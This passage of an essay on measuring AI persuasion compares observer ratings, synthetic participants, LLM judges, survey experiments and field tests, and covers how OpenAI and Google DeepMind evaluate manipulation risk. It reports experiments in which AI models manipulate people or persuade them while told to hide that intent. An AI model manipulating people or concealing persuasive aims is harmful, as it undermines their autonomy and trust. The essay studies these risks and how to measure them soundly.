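So the finding of no overall difference doesn't seem to depend on the ratings. The calculation is approximate, because the comparisons were not equally weighted and the paper is inconsistent about how many of them used single messages. But even if AI's lead in the ratings had been twice as large, the average of the other comparisons would be only about −0.04.

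Another of the paper's results does seem to depend on ratings. In the model with all three factors, GPT-3 was surprisingly more persuasive than the more capable GPT-4, by the 0.219 in the calculation above. Health is the only topic on which both wrote single messages, and there the GPT-3 results are ratings while the GPT-4 results are policy support and intentions. GPT-3's apparent advantage may therefore come from comparing ratings with measured outcomes.

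Chance would explain only about a quarter of the variation between the comparisons, so an average near zero also doesn't mean that AI and people are equally persuasive everywhere. The search ended in May 2025, so the most recent model included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the petition and canvassing experiments came too late.

### When nobody reads the message

Some researchers replace the recipient with a language model that predicts how a person would respond. This is an even less direct measure of persuasion than an observer's rating, because no person reads the message.

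Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, compared the predictions with real responses. They recruited 1,200 Americans, simulated 1,200 participants based on the real participants' characteristics, and invented another 1,200. The preprint gives the total as 3,200, which the published version, *From Synthetic to Human* (2025), corrects to 3,600. Each participant answered questions before and after reading a statement or chatting with an AI about climate change and plastic use.

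| Average change on a scale from 0 to 1 | Real people | Simulated | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to act | 0.007 | 0.107 | 0.187 |
| Support for climate policy | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.101 |
| Sustainable consumption | 0.017 | 0.139 | 0.246 |

The simulated participants overstated the changes by a factor of about 4 to 16, and the synthetic ones by about 7 to 27. The exact factors don't mean much when real people changed so little, but anyone who relied on the artificial participants would have expected a successful campaign and seen almost no effect. The artificial participants also reported large changes in how much single-use plastic they used, which a short conversation cannot have altered. Real people's answers to that question hardly changed.

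Synthetic participants could still help researchers choose between messages if they overstated every effect by the same factor, but the study provides no evidence that they can pick the best strategy. Across the four persuasion strategies, the changes in self-reported behaviour among synthetic participants correlated at −0.97 with those among real participants. That correlation comes from only four points, and the real changes were close to zero, so their order may be mostly noise.

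Doudkin and colleagues had already used 15,000 synthetic participants to narrow down the strategies. They kept the four that seemed to work best and dropped others, including an appeal to social norms. They did not test the rejected strategies on real people, so one of those might have worked better.

#### Language models as judges

A language model can also rate how persuasive a message is. Breum and colleagues (2024) found that AI agents and people gave their highest ratings to the same kind of argument, one that combined facts with expressions of trust, support and respect. This suggests that a model can sometimes replace human raters, but it doesn't show that the model can predict persuasion, because human ratings predict persuasion only weakly.

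Suppose that a model's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with human ratings across messages, and that human ratings have a correlation of 0.25 with actual persuasiveness, as O'Keefe's 58% implies. If the model knows nothing about persuasion beyond what the human ratings contain, its own correlation with persuasiveness is

*0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2*

A model with that correlation would pick the more persuasive of two messages about 56% of the time. It might do better if it has learned something from its training data that human raters overlook, or worse if it has biases of its own. Given only the two correlations, the correlation between the model's scores and the messages' actual effects could be anywhere from −0.38 to 0.78. To narrow that range, researchers have to compare the model's scores with the measured effects of the same messages, not just with human ratings.

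### What the AI companies measure

A company that tests its models for dangerous persuasion has to decide which of these measures to trust and whether a bad result should have consequences. In August 2024, OpenAI judged GPT-4o to be a medium risk overall because of persuasion alone. The model was a borderline medium risk for persuasion and a low risk in every other category, and OpenAI used the highest level in any category as the overall level. The tests behind this judgement included experiments that measured whether the model changed people's political opinions. OpenAI's later ChangeMyView evaluation relied on ratings.

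In April 2025, OpenAI downgraded persuasion as a risk. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake. An anonymous safety researcher thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through OpenAI's terms of service, and said the risk was hard to evaluate before a model's release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classifies the models by their capabilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, not by persuasiveness ratings or measured changes in people's views.

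The quiz experiment shows that researchers can measure how far a model changes people's answers in a short conversation. Predicting the effect of thousands of conversations during an election is much harder, so researchers should treat the results cautiously but keep collecting them.

By contrast, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its safety framework in September 2025, covering models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). This definition requires people's beliefs and behaviors to change, so a high persuasiveness rating would not meet it. The category is still in version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, which *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* dates to April 2026.

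The company's tests fit the definition. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. The researchers measured changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour, and gave some decisions real stakes. They call this a model's *efficacy* at manipulation, and separately measure its *propensity*, or how often it uses manipulative techniques. The two can differ, because a model may try to frighten or pressure people without changing what they do. Like a rating, propensity describes the messages and not their effect, but the researchers also checked whether particular techniques were associated with changes in participants.

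Google DeepMind (2026) bases tests of its models, including Gemini 3 Pro, on these experiments. The results could therefore affect safeguards, because the framework sets capability levels at which a model may need additional ones. But the company describes the level for harmful manipulation as exploratory, so it is less settled than a fixed limit on releases.

A 2024 Anthropic study by Durmus and colleagues also measured change, by asking people how far they agreed with a claim before and after reading an argument for it. Liu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that each generation of models is more persuasive than the last. But the study was research, not a test that a model had to pass before release.

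## How can a study show that someone was persuaded?

A study that claims an agent persuaded people has to rule out other explanations for its results. Each of these features removes one of them:

| What the researchers do | Explanation this rules out |
|---|---|
| Test the people the message is meant to persuade | Observers like the message, but its real audience would ignore it |
| Let chance decide who gets the message | The people who got it were more willing to begin with |
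| Include a control group that gets no persuasive message | People would have changed anyway, or after any conversation |
| Measure the outcome in the recipients | The message seemed convincing but changed nobody |
| Measure it again later, if they claim a lasting change | The effect was gone within days |

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports experiments that randomly assigned participants to an AI that either tried to get them to sign a real petition or chatted about a neutral subject such as recycling. People who agreed to sign had to enter their name and email address on a separate website, and the researchers counted only those who finished. The experiments lacked only a follow-up, which the researchers would need to claim that people became campaigners, but not to claim that they signed.

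Random assignment works only if researchers keep everyone in the comparison. Suppose a robot has no effect on physiotherapy attendance, so 240 of 400 patients attend in the group with the robot and 240 of 400 in the group without it. If 60 patients in the robot group send it away and only 12 of them attend, leaving those 60 out raises the group's attendance rate from 60% to 67%. In the petition experiments, 4.0% and 2.9% of participants dropped out after assignment, with no sign that dropout differed between AI models or strategies.

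What a study can show about persuasion depends on its control group. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, elite debaters raised agreement with a policy by 8.3 percentage points compared with a neutral chat, and AI raised it by another 4.6. Without the neutral chat, the study would have shown only that AI did better than the debaters.

The control group in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* read cards that also argued for one side, so those experiments compare a chatbot with one-sided text. On health, a chatbot without instructions to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preference. The chatbot may still have had an effect, since the cards may have been persuasive themselves.

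A study can include both kinds of comparison. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) compared AI messages with no message and with patient material written by experts. A single AI message raised the intention to take a stool test by 11.9 points compared with no message, and the expert material raised it by 7.1. For colonoscopy, the AI message had no clear advantage over the expert material (p = 0.795). The trial measured intentions, so it can't show how many people went for screening.

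### Small differences need large samples

In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed 30 meta-analyses of choices such as whether to use humour or tell a story. These covered 1,149 studies with 280,591 participants. The median difference in persuasiveness between two versions of a message was a correlation of 0.10, or about 0.2 standard deviations. A study needs about 780 people to detect a difference of that size 80% of the time, but the median study had 161 and would detect it only about a quarter of the time.

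The better choice also varies from study to study. Humorous messages were more persuasive on average, with a correlation of 0.12, but the 95% prediction interval, the range in which researchers expect the next similar study's result to fall, ran from −0.30 to 0.50. The next humorous message could therefore easily do worse than a serious one. The interval included both positive and negative values for 28 of the 30 choices. O'Keefe and Hoeken recommend testing several pairs of messages, because the result for one humorous message is poor evidence about humour in general.

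They also warn against reading small differences between messages as evidence that persuasion fails, because two messages can both work very well and have nearly the same effect. This makes it much easier to show that a robot persuades patients than to show which version persuades them best.

### Persuading people for real

A successful persuasion experiment changes what somebody thinks or does, which is a problem if the change could hurt them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* says that inducing real harm in an experiment isn't defensible, so it used invented investment funds, food supplements and non-profit organisations. Participants thought they could give up part of their bonus for a trial supply of a supplement that didn't exist. Afterwards, a video and a text explained this, and everyone had to take a quiz to check that they had understood.

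These precautions seem right, but they limit what the experiments can show, because the more dangerous the advice is, the less a test can resemble the situation that worries people. Someone may take a chance on an unfamiliar supplement for a small part of a bonus and still refuse to stop taking prescribed medicine.

Experiments on harmless topics raise ethical questions too. In the petition experiments, the researchers told the AI not to reveal that it was trying to persuade anyone. They explained the study to participants afterwards, but any signatures would remain on the petitions unless they were withdrawn.

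Ratings avoid these problems and are cheap enough to use for comparing many versions. These are the best arguments for keeping ratings, and the physiotherapy study shows how strong the cost argument can be.

### Redesigning the physiotherapy study

Vonschallen and colleagues recommend that future studies show observers videos instead of text. Videos would give a better impression of the robot's face and voice, but the patient would still be fictional. Testing persuasion requires patients who are due for a session and can decide not to go.

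In a redesigned study, patients agree in advance to take part in research on robot reminders, and a physiotherapist excludes anyone who shouldn't exercise. On the day of the session, the robot gives a randomly chosen half of the patients a plain reminder of the time and place, with an offer to accompany them. It tries to persuade the other half to attend. Because both groups meet the same robot, its novelty can't explain a difference in attendance.

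The persuasive robot talks for longer, so some of its effect could come from the company it provides. A clinic deciding whether to replace its reminders may not care why the robot works. Researchers who want to know whether the arguments matter would need a third group that has a friendly chat of the same length.

ChatGPT writes 20 sets of messages from the same prompt, each with replies to common objections. Physiotherapists check the sets for unsafe advice, and the robot uses a randomly chosen set with each patient. Letting a model talk freely would give every patient a different dialogue, but nobody could check its replies beforehand. In earlier research by the same team, physiotherapists and caregivers recommended trying to persuade a patient three times before giving up, and not trying at all if attending could cause harm. The robot therefore stops after three refusals and calls a physiotherapist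 if a patient mentions pain or illness.

The outcome is whether the patient attends that day. The person recording attendance doesn't know what the robot said, and the analysis includes patients who sent the robot away. Some patients will have good reason to stay in bed, such as flu, but random assignment should make them about equally common in both groups. The researchers also record pain and injuries, because getting patients to attend when they should have rested would be a bad result.

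Suppose that 60% of patients attend after a plain reminder and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 70%. With P₀ and P₁ as the two proportions, 80% power at the usual 5% significance level requires

*patients per group = 2.8² × [P₀(1 − P₀) + P₁(1 − P₁)] / (P₁ − P₀)²*

*= 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 353*

The study needs about 706 patients, 26 times as many as the 27 raters in the original. If attendance rose from 60% to 70%, the persuasion rate would be 25%, because the robot would have persuaded 10 of every 40 patients who would otherwise have stayed away.

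The calculation assumes that all 20 sets of messages work equally well. If their effects vary with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the power to draw a conclusion about the prompt falls only slightly, to about 78%. With a single set, it would fall to about 46%.

Adjusting for patients' past attendance records can reduce the number of patients the study needs. If past attendance has a correlation of 0.5 with attendance on the day, the number needed falls by a quarter, to about 265 per group. The before-and-after measurements that Jordan and colleagues tested use the same idea, but with attendance records nobody has to question the patients beforehand, so they have no earlier answer to stick to.

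To claim a lasting effect, the researchers would also have to count attendance over the following months, because a patient may go once to please the robot and skip the next session.

This study would show whether the robot persuades patients, but Vonschallen and colleagues wanted to know which information makes it more persuasive. If attendance were 70% with a basic robot and 73% with one given the patient's age and past profession, detecting the difference would take about 3,550 patients per group, or 7,100 in total. A clinic with ten new suitable patients a week could finish the comparison with a plain reminder in about 16 months. Comparing the two robots would take almost 14 years, whereas Vonschallen and colleagues collected all their ratings in one month.

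### Using ratings to narrow the choice

If a team uses ratings to discard weak drafts before a randomised test, the number it should discard depends on the message-level correlation between ratings and persuasion. Suppose the correlation is 0.25, as O'Keefe's 58% implies, and the team has ten drafts. If it keeps only the three best-rated drafts, the most persuasive of the ten will be among them about 45% of the time, compared with 30% if it picks three at random. If it drops only the three worst-rated drafts, it will lose the most persuasive one about 18% of the time, compared with 30% if it drops three at random.

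Ratings this weak are better for ruling out a few drafts than for choosing the best one. Dropping three drafts out of ten still makes the randomised test considerably cheaper. Researchers should report how many drafts they dropped and why, because the test doesn't measure how those drafts would have done.

Researchers can rely more on ratings if they have calibrated them by having people rate messages whose effects are already known from experiments, then checking how closely the ratings match those effects. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten messages on 13,544 Americans and measured environmental attitudes and behaviour. A panel could rate the same ten messages in an afternoon, and researchers could compare those ratings with the measured effects.

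Ten messages wouldn't be enough, though. For a calibration, each message is one data point, with its average rating and its measured effect. If the calibration finds a correlation of 0.5, the uncertainty depends on the number of messages:

| Messages in the calibration | 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.68 to 0.96 |
| 10 | −0.19 to 0.86 |
| 30 | 0.17 to 0.73 |
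| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 |

Recruiting 2,500 raters instead of 25 would make each message's average rating very precise, but the correlation between ratings and actual persuasion would still be based on only ten messages. With so few, a correlation of 0.5 is compatible with ratings being an excellent guide to persuasion or a slightly misleading one.

The experiments that measure the messages' actual effects must also be large, or noise will hide any agreement between those effects and the ratings. At 1,000 people per message, a calibration with 100 messages needs 100,000 people. A single research team is unlikely to pay for this to validate a questionnaire, so it would make sense for teams to share the data. The result would apply only to similar questions, raters and messages. For example, a scale that works for smokers judging advertisements may not work for observers judging a robot.

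### Choosing messages with a survey experiment

A survey experiment is a middle way between ratings and a test of behaviour. Researchers randomly assign people to see a message or nothing, then ask about their own attitudes or intentions. Tappin and Hewitt calculated whether a public health campaign should pay for one before choosing its message. The money could otherwise buy more advertising, so the test has to improve the message enough to make up for the smaller audience:

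*people influenced = (budget − cost of messages and test) / cost per person influenced × improvement in the message*

The example uses data from 376 real campaigns about COVID-19 vaccines, which spent an average of $105,000 each and paid about $3.41 for each person whose attitude changed. With that budget, a campaign that spends $1,000 on one message and the rest on advertising changes the attitudes of about 30,500 people. The $2,675 test described earlier, with two messages and 900 people, pays for itself if it leads to a message only about 1.6% more effective.

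Under Tappin and Hewitt's best guesses, the small test increases the campaign's impact by 4%, or about 1,200 people. It reduces the impact by 2% under their pessimistic assumptions and increases it by 21% under their optimistic ones. A larger test, with seven messages and 4,500 people, increases the impact by 8% under the best guesses but reduces it by 8% under the pessimistic assumptions. For a campaign of this size, the small test looks like the safer choice. Campaigns with more money gain more from testing, because a better message reaches more people.

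How well a survey predicts which message will work better in an actual campaign depends heavily on the correlation between a message's effects in the two settings. Their best guess is 0.5. At that value, if a survey correctly identifies which of two messages has the larger effect on its respondents, that message will also have the larger effect in the campaign about two thirds of the time.

Tappin and Hewitt acknowledge that the evidence for 0.5 is thin. They found only one public health study that tested the same messages in both a survey and the field, and it covered just four text messages about vaccination appointments. Messages with videos did better in the survey, while wording that told people the vaccine was already theirs did better in the field. The message that combined the two did well in both settings, so a campaign that picked the survey's winner would have chosen well.

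The rest of the evidence is less direct. In Switzerland, a survey predicted which immigrants voters had accepted for citizenship ten years earlier, with a correlation of about 0.5, but it didn't test persuasive messages. Twelve pairs of survey and field results on political behaviour had a rank correlation of 0.73. The comparison of 317 studies described earlier implies a correlation of at least 0.85 between self-reports and behaviour, but it doesn't cover other differences between a survey and a campaign. The range that Tappin and Hewitt consider, from 0.2 to 0.8, summarises what is known better than the single figure of 0.5.

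They propose a *parallel megastudy* to get a better estimate. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) defines a megastudy as a massive field experiment with many different treatments. In the parallel version, researchers test the same large set of messages in a survey and in the field at the same time. This would show how much the messages differ and how well the survey predicts the field results.

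Adding ratings to such a study would cost very little. If each rater judged ten messages, 250 people could provide 25 ratings for each of 100 messages. The researchers could then compare ratings, survey effects and field effects for the same messages, a calibration that rating studies lack.

### Attitude change is a stand-in too

Survey experiments measure a change in the recipient, so they support much stronger claims than ratings do. But a change on a survey scale doesn't show that someone went on to get vaccinated or visit a physiotherapist. For their vaccination figures, Tappin and Hewitt assume that 60% of people who come to favour the vaccine go on to get it, while estimates from other research range from 33% to 55%.

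A more serious problem arises if the message that changes the most minds isn't the one that gets the most people to act. In the second petition experiment, telling the AI to provide facts about the issue was among the best strategies for raising support for a petition. But it was the worst of eight for getting signatures, increasing them by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that combined all the strategies. The AI changed attitudes mostly among people who did not already support the petition, and increased signing mostly among those who did. An AI may therefore need different strategies to win over opponents and to get supporters to act.

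Hewitt and Tappin both worked on these experiments, and the results seem to count against their earlier guess of a 0.5 correlation. Across the eight strategies, effects on support and on signing had a correlation of only 0.18, but with so few strategies that estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval about −0.60 to 0.79). For the 15 conditions in the first experiment, the interval is about −0.47 to 0.55. A correlation of 0.5 is still possible, but the data give no reason to expect one.

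People may also ignore a message that would have worked if they had read it. Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* describes an experiment by Thad Kousser and colleagues with about 148,000 conservative voters in Texas before the 2024 election. A randomly chosen half received videos, text messages, television spots and postcards about how officials keep elections secure. The campaign did not increase turnout or general confidence in elections, although similar messages had large effects in survey experiments. Survey participants are paid to look at the messages, while voters can throw a postcard away. The campaign also targeted people who were likely to be sceptical, so inattention may not fully explain the result.

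### What a paper can claim

A paper should name the thing it measured and the people it measured it in. For two versions of the physiotherapy robot, different kinds of evidence would support these claims:

| Evidence | Claim it can support |
|---|---|
| Observers rate one dialogue from each prompt | Observers found dialogue A more convincing than dialogue B |
| Observers rate many dialogues from each prompt | Observers tend to find dialogues from prompt A more convincing |
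| Randomly assigned patients say whether they plan to go | Prompt A made patients more willing to attend than prompt B |
| Randomly assigned patients attend or stay away | Prompt A persuaded more patients to attend that day than prompt B |

With ratings alone, researchers can also say that prompt A is worth testing with patients. They shouldn't write that it "motivates patients" or "is more persuasive". They should use the word "perceived" in the abstract as well as the methods section, because many people read only the abstract.

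This happened in the physiotherapy preprint. In the abstract, Vonschallen and colleagues first refer to "perceived persuasiveness", but in the next sentence they write that "persuasiveness significantly benefited" when the robot knew how old the patient was and what job they used to do. Besides dropping the word "perceived", the sentence turns a result about one dialogue into a general claim about information. A more accurate version would be:

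> Observers rated the robot as slightly more assertive and expressive in a dialogue that ChatGPT wrote using the patient's age and past profession. They found messages with these qualities more convincing. We did not test whether the robot would persuade patients.
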